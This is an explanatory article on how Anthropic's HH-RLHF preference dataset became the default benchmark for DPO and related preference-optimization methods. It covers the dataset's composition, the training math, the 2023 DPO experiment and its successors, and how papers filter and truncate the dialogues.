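# Anthropic's HH-RLHF as the default testbed for academic preference-optimization research

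## The dataset and the parts of a preference-optimization experiment

HH-RLHF is a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and a chatbot, which the AI company Anthropic made public in 2022. Each dialogue ends with two alternative replies from the chatbot, along with a human worker's choice between them. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", the two qualities Anthropic was after, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique the company wanted the data for. Researchers use such data for preference optimization, which means training a language model to favour the kind of reply people preferred.

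Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dialogues to build an assistant, but academic researchers mostly use them to test whether a new training method beats an old one. This use became common after Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the method of that name (DPO) on the dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reported over 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. It also reviewed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the data as a benchmark for optimization methods or cited the work as background.

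### What the dataset contains

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test their training techniques, and they left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the workers who compared the models' replies. Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who chatted with Anthropic's own language models, nearly all of them with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked one to continue with. On the helpful task, workers asked for advice or for help with a text and picked the better reply. On the harmless task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest reported preference and weighted the rest equally.

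In the red-teaming dialogues, workers selected the more harmful reply, so their selections have to be reversed to produce harmlessness labels for training. Chehbouni and colleagues accordingly treat the reply labeled "chosen" as the less harmful of the two, though many of these replies are still poor. The conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so a long dialogue tends to get worse, and its later pairs start from a history in which the assistant has already misbehaved.

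The two parts also differ in which models wrote the replies. Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 helpful comparisons with an early model, 52,000 with a system that typically generated 16 replies and kept the one a scoring model rated highest, and 22,000 with models that had already learned from earlier feedback. All but 2,000 of the roughly 44,000 red-teaming comparisons date from the first round. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. If that ratio holds throughout, the 170,000 entries come from closer to 40,000 separate conversations, and entries share a lot of text.

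Chehbouni and colleagues count 160,800 preference pairs for training and 8,552 for testing, with the helpful part making up about 73% of the dataset. The average prompt is about 155 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the average reply is about 70. In the helpful part, chosen replies are longer than rejected ones, averaging 85 tokens against 77. Their totals imply the reverse for the harmless part, where chosen replies average roughly 39 tokens and rejected ones roughly 50.

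Each entry consists of two transcripts that differ only in the last reply. The turns are labeled "Human" and "Assistant". In an invented example, a person asks, "My basil keeps wilting. What am I doing wrong?" The chosen transcript might end with "Usually that means too much water or too little. Is the soil dry an inch down?" and the rejected one with "Basil is a popular herb in Italian cooking." In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, meaning everything before the last reply, $y_w$ is the chosen response (w for "winner"), and $y_l$ is the rejected response (l for "loser").

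### Base model, supervised fine-tuning and reference model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides training after pretraining into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A typical HH-RLHF experiment uses the first two.

A preference-optimization experiment starts with a base model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token. The model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to any reply $y$ after any prompt $x$, equal to the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. That product is tiny for a reply of 70 tokens, so people work with its logarithm, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Raising a reply's log-probability by 1 makes the reply about 2.7 times as likely.

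A base model doesn't reliably answer questions and may just as easily follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given replies by raising the log-probability of each of their tokens. HH-RLHF came with no ready-made SFT model, so Rafailov and colleagues made their own by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen replies alone. In the textbook version of DPO, the starting model generates both replies in every pair, but Anthropic's in-house models generated the ones in HH-RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also used the fine-tuning because it brings the starting model at least somewhat closer to those in-house models.

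After SFT, the experimenter freezes one copy of the model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and continues training a second copy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, because a learned score is only reliable on text resembling what it was fitted to, and without the penalty the model can collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over.

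### From choices to scores

A preference label records which reply won and nothing about the size of the win. It is also noisy: on a sample of the data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. What's needed is a rule that turns a pair of hidden quality scores into a *probability* of winning. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

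$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ given the prompt $x$. $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to that prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

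As Lambert points out, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. That constant can vary from prompt to prompt, which means that a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first reply is better than the second. Because Bradley-Terry gives each reply a single score, it also can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or a lasting disagreement between two workers about what counts as helpful, and it treats both as noise.

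In the classic pipeline the scores come from a reward model. This is a language model with one extra layer, which reads the network's internal state at the end of the reply and outputs a single number. Training it means making the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, or equivalently minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

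Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $D$ for the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over its preference pairs. A reward model that gives both replies in a pair the same score has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on that pair. The loss falls to 0.127 if the model scores the chosen reply 2 points higher, and rises to 2.127 if it scores the rejected reply 2 points higher. According to Lambert, researchers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data because the models overfit quickly.

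### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm classically used to train a language model with the reward model. The language model $\pi_\theta$ receives a prompt and writes a new reply, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to make high-scoring replies more likely. PPO maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence measures drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own replies, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so low that they suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. Since PPO needs only prompts once the reward model exists, they could train on 137,000 prompts from their dataset plus 369,000 generated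 by a language model. The drawbacks are that the experimenter has to train several networks and generate text throughout, and that the process is often unstable.

### DPO

DPO goes after the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. The trick is algebraic. For any score $r$, an exact formula gives the model that maximizes PPO's objective:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

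In words, take the reference model's probability for each reply, multiply it by a factor that grows with the score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute in practice. But one can solve the equation for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

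Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is a loss containing nothing but quantities that a language model can compute directly. Let $\Delta(y)$ stand for $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the log-ratio of a reply's probabilities under the two models. The loss is then

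$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with each reply's score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The log-ratio is the change in the reply's log-probability since training began.

Take one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented log-probabilities:

| Reply | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
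|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −80 | −78 | +2 |
| Rejected | −75 | −78 | −3 |

The margin is $2 - (-3) = 5$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Then $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. Before training, both changes were zero, so the loss was $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

The trained model in the table assigns the two replies equal probability. The loss still fell because it measures change relative to the reference model, which gave the rejected reply a higher probability. The loss also doesn't show how the margin of 5 arose. If the chosen reply's log-probability had dropped by 1 and the rejected reply's by 6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the reply people preferred would have become less likely. The changes are also small when spread over a whole reply. A gain of 2 over 73 tokens, the average length of a chosen reply in HH-RLHF, makes each token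 less than 3% more probable.

How much each pair changes the model depends on how well the model already orders it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by the probability that the implied scores still assign to the wrong ordering. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. A pair with a scaled margin of −0.5, where the implied scores rank the rejected response higher, gets a weight of 0.622. The paper reports that without this weighting, the model can degenerate into repeating words.

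A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, even though $\beta$ multiplies the margin that training tries to increase. With a large $\beta$, the loss flattens out after a small movement, and training then moves the model little further. At $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 1 brings the loss down to 0.474, while at $\beta = 0.1$ the same loss requires a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

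DPO also takes little compute, which surely helps explain its appeal to university groups. Chehbouni and colleagues, who worked with models of under 3 billion parameters, needed about four hours on four A100 GPUs for one pass of SFT and two passes of DPO over the data.

### Evaluation

The easiest check uses the test pairs unchanged. The experimenter multiplies each reply's log-ratio by $\beta$ to get an implied score, then counts how often the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one. The pair in the table would count as correct, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. This tests whether the model can rank text that Anthropic's models wrote, but it gives no direct information about the text the trained model writes itself.

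To evaluate the trained model, researchers have it answer the test prompts and grade its answers with either a reward model or a judge. A reward model gives each answer a score. A judge is a language model, usually much stronger than the one being tested, that receives two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The tested model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The win rate depends on the opponent, or baseline, which in HH-RLHF experiments is often the chosen reply from the test pair. Against that baseline, a win rate of 60% means that in 60 out of 100 cases the judge preferred the new model's reply to one that an Anthropic model wrote in or before 2022 and that a crowdworker picked over a single alternative.

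## How the 2023 DPO experiment made HH-RLHF the default

The custom of testing new models against the chosen replies in HH-RLHF goes back to the DPO paper of May 2023. Researchers used the dataset before then, but often with other models and a different measure.

### Use before and alongside DPO

trlX, an open-source library from the research group CarperAI for training language models with reinforcement learning, gave researchers an early way to start working with the dataset. Its example scripts included a set for HH-RLHF, so newcomers could start from working code. A Pythia model trained with PPO on the dataset was also free to download, and Rafailov and colleagues used it as their PPO baseline for dialogue instead of training their own.

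Several methods from the same months were designed to keep the benefits of PPO without its complexity. RAFT samples several replies to a prompt, keeps the one a reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the language model on it. RRHF also starts from several replies, but trains the language model to assign higher probabilities to those with higher scores. PRO extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. All three papers tested their methods on HH-RLHF.

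*CycleAlign* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how such comparisons worked. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, had LLaMA-7B write several replies to each, and asked ChatGPT to rank the replies. They then trained LLaMA on the ranking with the loss from either RRHF or PRO. Where ChatGPT's ranking of the replies agreed with the order of the probabilities LLaMA assigned to them, the researchers added the shared part to ChatGPT's prompt as an example for later rounds. HH-RLHF supplied the prompts and a common basis for comparison with other methods, but its human labels played no role in this training.

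Hong and colleagues compared the models using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. LLaMA-7B scored 40.7 without further training, 58.7 with PPO, 63.1 with RRHF, 67.4 with PRO and 68.4 with CycleAlign, while ChatGPT scored 70.4. The PPO and RRHF scores came directly from the PRO paper. Reusing published scores saves a lot of computing, but it only makes sense if both papers use the same dataset, test prompts and reward model.

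Their results also give a reason to distrust the reward model's scores. On the harmless prompts, with Alpaca-7B (a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions) as the starting model, PRO scored higher than CycleAlign, 73.1 to 71.3. But in direct comparisons of the same two models' replies, GPT-4 preferred CycleAlign's by 70% to 29%, and human annotators preferred them by 69% to 22%.

### The dialogue experiment, step by step

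Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In one, a model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true score of every continuation. In another, the model summarized Reddit posts. For that task, they had an existing SFT model to build on, and they checked GPT-4's judgments against those of human readers. The third task, dialogue, used HH-RLHF and was the least controlled of the three because it had no true score, no existing SFT model and no human check.

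The experiment started from Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Fine-tuning it on the chosen replies produced an SFT model. This model was DPO's starting point and reference model, and one of the baselines. It also generated the candidate replies for a stronger baseline, best of 128.

If fine-tuning on the chosen replies yields a poor model, DPO and most of its competitors perform worse. The experiment can still show that DPO improves on its starting point, but not how the result compares with a model trained from a better one.

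The DPO stage used β = 0.1 and updated the model's parameters once per batch of 64 preference pairs. The optimizer was RMSprop, which scales each parameter's step based on the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, rose linearly from zero to 1e-6 over the first 150 updates, or about 6% of the roughly 2,500 updates in one pass over the 160,800 training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues say they did almost no tuning of these settings.

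The DPO experiment used only the test dialogues with a single exchange, one message from the person and one reply. Each model wrote replies at several sampling temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. GPT-4 then saw the new reply and the dataset's chosen reply in random order and picked the more helpful one.

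DPO had four competitors:

- the SFT model;
- the untrained Pythia-2.8B with two example dialogues in its prompt;
- the PPO model from trlX;
- best of 128, in which the SFT model writes 128 replies to each prompt and a reward model, trained on the same preference data, selects one.

Best of 128 is simple and strong, but running a chatbot this way takes a lot of compute. With replies averaging about 70 tokens, the model has to write roughly 9,000 tokens for every question it answers. DPO needs extra compute only once, during training. The experiment stopped at 128 because larger numbers of samples brought no further gain.

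### What the headline claim covers

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies, and that it did as well as best of 128 or better. Best of 128 is not computationally efficient, so the first claim means that DPO beat the SFT model it started from, the prompted base model and the PPO model. The PPO model never did better than the base model with any prompt or temperature they tried.

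The second half is more interesting, because the authors treat best of 128 as a rough stand-in for a PPO model that works. They give two reasons. Both methods pursue a high score from a reward model trained on the same preferences, and in the summarization task, where PPO did work, DPO had come out ahead of both PPO and best-of-N sampling. (Against human-written summaries, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's 57%.)

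This argument is reasonable but indirect. Best of 128 can only select among replies that the SFT model already writes. PPO can shift the model towards replies that would rarely appear among 128 samples, and these could be better replies or worse ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A near-tie with best of 128 therefore doesn't show how DPO compares with a well-run PPO on HH-RLHF.

Later researchers sometimes overlooked this. Chehbouni and colleagues chose DPO to train models for their audit of HH-RLHF, citing the 2023 paper as evidence that it had performed better than other RLHF methods on this dataset.

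How large was the improvement over the chosen replies? Rafailov and colleagues show the dialogue win rates only as curves, but replications give an idea. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, followed the same training and evaluation procedure and got these win rates for ordinary DPO:

| Model | DPO's win rate against the chosen replies |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.8% |
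| Pythia-2.8B | 51.5% |

At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO barely beats the chosen replies, and with half as many parameters it loses to them. If the 2023 experiment had used Pythia-1.4B, it probably wouldn't have produced the headline result that DPO beats the chosen replies. The finding that DPO improves on its own starting point is more robust, because that comparison doesn't depend on how good Anthropic's models were in 2022.

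The curves also show that DPO's win rate peaks fairly early in training and then drops slightly. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether the drop was due to over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its replies get worse, but left the question to future work.

### Why other groups copied it

The released DPO code made the dialogue experiment the easiest of the three to repeat. It includes loaders for three datasets, of which the paper's experiments used only HH-RLHF. The other two contain preference data from Reddit and StackExchange. The one complete example in the instructions trains Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, with one command for SFT and another for DPO, and the code downloads the data automatically. The developers also put their training logs online, so a newcomer can check whether a run is going as it should.

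On four 80 GB A100 chips, SFT takes about an hour and a half and DPO about two and three quarter hours, for a total of about 17 chip-hours. At a rental price of, say, $2 per chip-hour, the experiment costs about $34.

The loss function is also short. Rafailov and colleagues print it in fewer than ten lines of code in the paper's appendix. Researchers who want to test a better loss can rewrite those lines and leave everything else unchanged. This is also good scientific practice, because if two runs share the data, the base model, the SFT stage and the judge, a difference between them larger than chance must come from the loss.

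Chehbouni and colleagues give some evidence that the original settings are also safe to reuse. They searched over batch sizes and learning rates for their own models and found that the original values, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6, worked best. Two of their three base models came from outside the Pythia family, so the settings aren't specific to Pythia.

Wu and colleagues show that the best β depends on the data. With Pythia-1.4B on HH-RLHF, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from about 42% to 33%. They then built a second version of the dataset, replacing the rejected replies with replies from an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B so that the two replies in a pair differed more in quality. On that version, a higher β helped. The customary 0.1 thus suits HH-RLHF, where the two replies are often close in quality, and a method that wins at β = 0.1 on HH-RLHF may have to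 be compared with a different baseline on data where the best β is higher.

### What the successors took over

*β-DPO* itself grew out of this observation. In place of a fixed β, Wu and colleagues compute one for every batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the average margin between the implied scores of chosen and rejected replies in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average of that margin over earlier batches, $\beta_0$ is the usual 0.1, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly β responds. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a batch's average margin is 0.5 above the running average, β rises to 0.13, which makes the update more cautious on a batch whose pairs the model already separates easily. The method also discards a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusually large margins in either direction, on the theory that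 these are uninformative or mislabeled.

With the rest of the 2023 setup unchanged, the win rate of Pythia-2.8B rose from 51.5% to 57.1%, and the two smaller models gained about 4 and 6 points. The comparison also includes DPO with only the changing β and DPO with only the filter. The filter helped the smallest model more, and the changing β helped the largest more.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, edited the loss in another place. They had noticed that under DPO the model drifts away from the reference model faster on rejected replies than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, measures the drift token by token. For every position in a reply $y$, it takes the KL divergence between the reference model's and the trained model's probabilities for the next token, and it adds these up to a total $D(y)$. The loss for a pair becomes

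$$-\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\,\delta\big), \qquad \delta = \beta\,\big[D(y_l) - D(y_w)\big]$$

where $u$ is DPO's usual scaled margin and $\alpha$ is again a strength setting, with no connection to the one in *β-DPO*. Take a pair with $u = 0.5$, for which DPO's loss is 0.474. If the drift is 7 on the rejected reply and 3 on the chosen one, then $\delta = 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. The model now has a reason to bring down its drift on the rejected reply as well as to widen the margin. (In the better of the paper's two versions, the gradient ignores $D(y_w)$, so the model can't lower the loss by drifting further on the chosen reply.)

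On HH-RLHF, Zeng and colleagues again fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' replies with the chosen ones. DPO and both versions of TDPO had win rates of at least 50% at a temperature of 0.75. The researchers added a measure of diversity, the entropy of 25 sampled replies, which was 3.2 for DPO and 4.9 for TDPO. Their measure of accuracy was 59.4% for DPO and 67.3% for TDPO. In a further test, they used trlX for the PPO baseline, as the DPO paper had.

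Zeng and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ on the film-review task before settling on 0.5, but they ran DPO with β at its inherited 0.1. A new method usually brings a new setting, which its inventors have every reason to tune, while the old method runs on its defaults. With HH-RLHF the harm is probably limited because 0.1 seems to be a good choice there, but a gain of a few points could partly reflect the extra tuning.

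By 2025, researchers were also using HH-RLHF to check their code. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) studied a variant of DPO that scores each segment of a reply for qualities such as clarity and correctness. HH-RLHF has no such scores, so they ran their main experiments on HelpSteer-2D, a dataset of 6,400 prompts that does. They ran ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF purely as a sanity check on their code, a use that suits a dataset when people already know roughly what results to expect.

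Two 2026 papers stay very close to the original experiment. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses DPO's tendency to make the chosen reply less probable even as the loss falls. It changes the optimizer to compute each gradient at slightly shifted parameters, then apply it to the original ones. Shifting the whole network would nearly double the computation, so the method shifts only the last layer. Luo, Deng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6, citing the DPO paper for both, but used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

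Generating replies is cheap but human labels are expensive, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs of replies a researcher with a fixed labeling budget should send to annotators to get the best model from DPO. The theory is new, but the experiments use film reviews and HH-RLHF, two of the three tasks from the 2023 DPO experiment. As in 2023, they fine-tune Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies in HH-RLHF, apply DPO and report win rates against the chosen replies.

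Other papers kept the data and the opponent but replaced the model. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from a language model's internal state how well its reply will score. While the model writes, the method nudges that state towards higher predicted scores, without any fine-tuning. The paper tests this on Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B, two chat models already trained to follow instructions, and uses three newer judges, including GPT-5.1.

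| Paper | Date | Model | Kept from the 2023 experiment | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | April 2024 | Pythia-2.8B | SFT on chosen replies, GPT-4 win rate against chosen replies | Loss; added a diversity measure |
| Wu and colleagues | July 2024 | Pythia-410M, 1.4B and 2.8B | Training settings, GPT-4 win rate against chosen replies | β varies by batch; added smaller models |
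| Chehbouni and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-2 large, Pythia-2.8B, OPT-2.7B | SFT on chosen replies, DPO, all main settings | Safety tests instead of win rates |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | May 2025 | Pythia | DPO on HH-RLHF, as a code check | Main tests on another dataset |
| Luo and colleagues | March 2026 | Pythia-2.8B | Batch size and learning rate | Optimizer, judge |
| Ashrafi and colleagues | April 2026 | Vicuna-7B, Hermes-3-8B | Win rate against chosen replies | Model, judges, no fine-tuning in the new method |
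| Han and colleagues | June 2026 | Pythia-2.8B | SFT on chosen replies, DPO, win rate against chosen replies | Choice of pairs to label |

Papers keep different parts of HH-RLHF, so "DPO on HH-RLHF" can mean quite different things. Wu and colleagues report a 51.5% win rate for it against the dataset's chosen replies. Ashrafi and colleagues, who ran DPO as a baseline, report 81.2%, also against chosen replies, with Vicuna-7B, judged by GPT-5.1. The gap has to do with the base model, the judge and the selection of test prompts, and doesn't mean that DPO itself had improved.

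Even researchers who try to copy the DPO paper's training exactly can differ in how long they train. Wu and colleagues say they follow the DPO protocol and train for one pass over the data, while Chehbouni and colleagues describe their procedure as identical to the DPO paper's and train for two.

Some 2026 papers borrow a single component. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* copies the judge's instructions almost word for word. It changes the opening question from "more helpful" to "more helpful and harmless" but keeps a later instruction to explain which reply is more helpful. *TPMM-DPO* trains and tests on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, with SFT on the chosen replies, and adds 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback to see whether the results extend to other data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses HH-RLHF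 as one of three datasets, alongside Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, and compares the trained models with the SFT model rather than with the chosen replies.

*LSC-DPO* (October 2026) shows how widely the protocol is now shared. For its test on HH-RLHF, it cites both the DPO paper and *β-DPO* as the source of the procedure, and it still uses a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. Its main test is AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, but it chose its method's settings on a separate portion of HH-RLHF before running that test. HH-RLHF thus serves as a convenient dataset for tuning as well as a benchmark. Tuning there is a sensible way to avoid tuning on the test, though it assumes that settings that work well on HH-RLHF also work well elsewhere, and the experiments with β suggest that this assumption can fail.

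### How common this use is

These papers show that the 2023 experiment is still in use, but they give little evidence of what share of preference research relies on it. The best evidence is a survey by Chehbouni and colleagues of 100 papers that cite Anthropic's 2022 paper. They chose the ones Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, based on citation counts, venue, date and other factors. For each paper, they recorded its field, why it cited Anthropic's work and whether it used the dataset. They were struck that fewer than half were about safety, since Anthropic had collected the data partly to make models safer.

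The survey's finding that most papers use HH-RLHF as an optimization benchmark or cite the work as background doesn't show how many trained on the data, because it groups both uses together. Chehbouni and colleagues also acknowledge that Google Scholar's ranking may have left out older and less cited papers. The less cited ones probably include many small studies testing new loss functions, which seem most likely to have copied the DPO experiment.

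The 2024 count of more than 1,000 citations includes all citations of the 2022 paper, even those only for its training method. The count of more than 200 models, also from 2024, comes from a listing on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and can state which data they used. It omits models that were never uploaded, which probably include most models from academic comparisons of loss functions.

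## How dialogues are filtered, shortened and reduced to one turn

Before training on HH-RLHF, researchers decide which parts of the dataset to keep, how to handle long dialogues, and how much of each conversation to show the model. Because these decisions differ, one paper can train on more than twice as many preference pairs as another while both report results on HH-RLHF. Papers often describe these decisions in only a line or two of an appendix.

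### Which pairs stay in

Chehbouni and colleagues count 160,800 pairs in the full training set. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) dropped dialogues with more than five exchanges or 2,048 tokens, and those with a human message over 128 tokens or a reply over 512. This removed only about 3% of the training set, leaving about 156,000 dialogues.

Leaving out whole subsets removes far more data. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained reward models on a mixture of datasets that included HH-RLHF. Their RLHFlow project distributes a version of HH-RLHF, in a standard format, that contains only the helpful part. This version is the default source for *hh_rlhf_helpful_dataset*, a loading function in PyTorch's torchtune library. Going by the counts in Anthropic's 2022 paper, anyone who relies on this function trains on roughly 118,000 pairs and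 no red-teaming dialogues.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, uses both parts of the dataset but only their "base" subsets, which come from the first round of data collection. That leaves about 86,000 pairs and excludes, among others, the 52,000 helpful comparisons of best-of-16 replies. If the test pairs also come from the base subsets, their chosen replies are probably easier to beat than those in the full dataset. The researchers also remove the labels that mark who is speaking.

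*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* has the smallest training set, with 35,908 harmless and 34,873 helpful pairs. Its appendix mentions only a filter that drops samples of more than 512 tokens (the main text has "fewer than" 512, evidently a slip). This filter can't fully explain the size, because it would have to remove 56% of the pairs to shrink 160,800 to 70,781. If 56% of samples were longer than 512 tokens, the average would be at least 287 tokens even if all the others were empty. But the average prompt and reply together come to about 225 tokens by Chehbouni and colleagues' figures.

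Helpful pairs make up 73% of the full dataset, so the near-even split is another sign that these researchers also started from the base subsets, where the two parts are about the same size. If they did, as seems most likely, the length filter removed about a fifth of the helpful pairs and a seventh of the harmless ones.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, report 112,000 training pairs and describe the dataset as "preprocessed". The number is close to the size of the helpful part, but filtering both parts by length could equally have produced it.

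| Source | Training pairs | Explanation for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 160,800 | Full training set |
| Gao and colleagues | About 156,000 | Dropped very long dialogues and messages |
| PyTorch's default version | Roughly 118,000 (estimate) | Helpful part only |
| Xu and colleagues | 112,000 | "Preprocessed" |
| *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* | About 86,000 (estimate) | Base subsets only |
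| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | 70,781 | Dropped samples over 512 tokens, probably from the base subsets |

Does it matter which pairs stay in? The weak-labeling paper offers some evidence, because it reports results for each part separately. Its method trains a small model on 30% of the human labels and has it label the remaining pairs. A larger model then trains on those pairs with DPO, giving more weight to the ones the small model was confident about. The comparison is with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. The scores below are the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's reply to the SFT model's, with OPT-1.3B as the larger model:

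| Data | All human labels | Labels from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless part | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| Helpful part | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Both parts together | 71.9 | 69.9 |

With OPT-1.3B, the new method won on each part alone but lost on the two together. Chance may account for some of this, since each number comes from a single training run. The new method won all three comparisons with the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Still, a group that tested OPT-1.3B on only one version of the data could have reported either a win or a loss on HH-RLHF, depending on the version it used.

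Filtering also changes how many pairs a given percentage represents. The same paper gives 34,000 labeled pairs as an example of 20% of HH-RLHF, which is right for the full dataset, but 20% of the 70,781 pairs left after filtering is about 14,000. Any estimate of how many human labels the method needs depends on which number applies.

### Where a long dialogue is cut

Researchers can truncate a long dialogue, or cut off one end, instead of dropping it. The documentation of Cerebras, an AI chip maker, defines the two usual modes: "keep_start" keeps the beginning of the text and "keep_end" keeps the end.

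The code released with the DPO paper limits the prompt and reply together to 512 tokens and the prompt to 256, but it applies the prompt limit only when the total exceeds 512. It then shortens the prompt first and, if the text is still too long, the replies as well. The DPO code in OptimalScale's training library follows the same two steps and keeps the end of the text by default. This is the natural choice for dialogue, because the prompt ends with the message that the reply has to answer.

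According to a comment in PyTorch's code for preference data, its truncation differs from that of the original DPO code, which shortens prompts first and then responses. Two groups can therefore use the same dataset, loss and overall length limit and still train on different text.

An invented conversation with three exchanges illustrates how truncation can affect a label. A woman writes that she is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for a dinner menu (40 tokens). The assistant suggests one (190 tokens). She asks how to time the main course (20 tokens), and the assistant explains (170 tokens). Finally, she asks what to serve for dessert (12 tokens). One candidate reply describes an almond cake (90 tokens), the other poached pears (60 tokens). She picks the pears because of the allergy.

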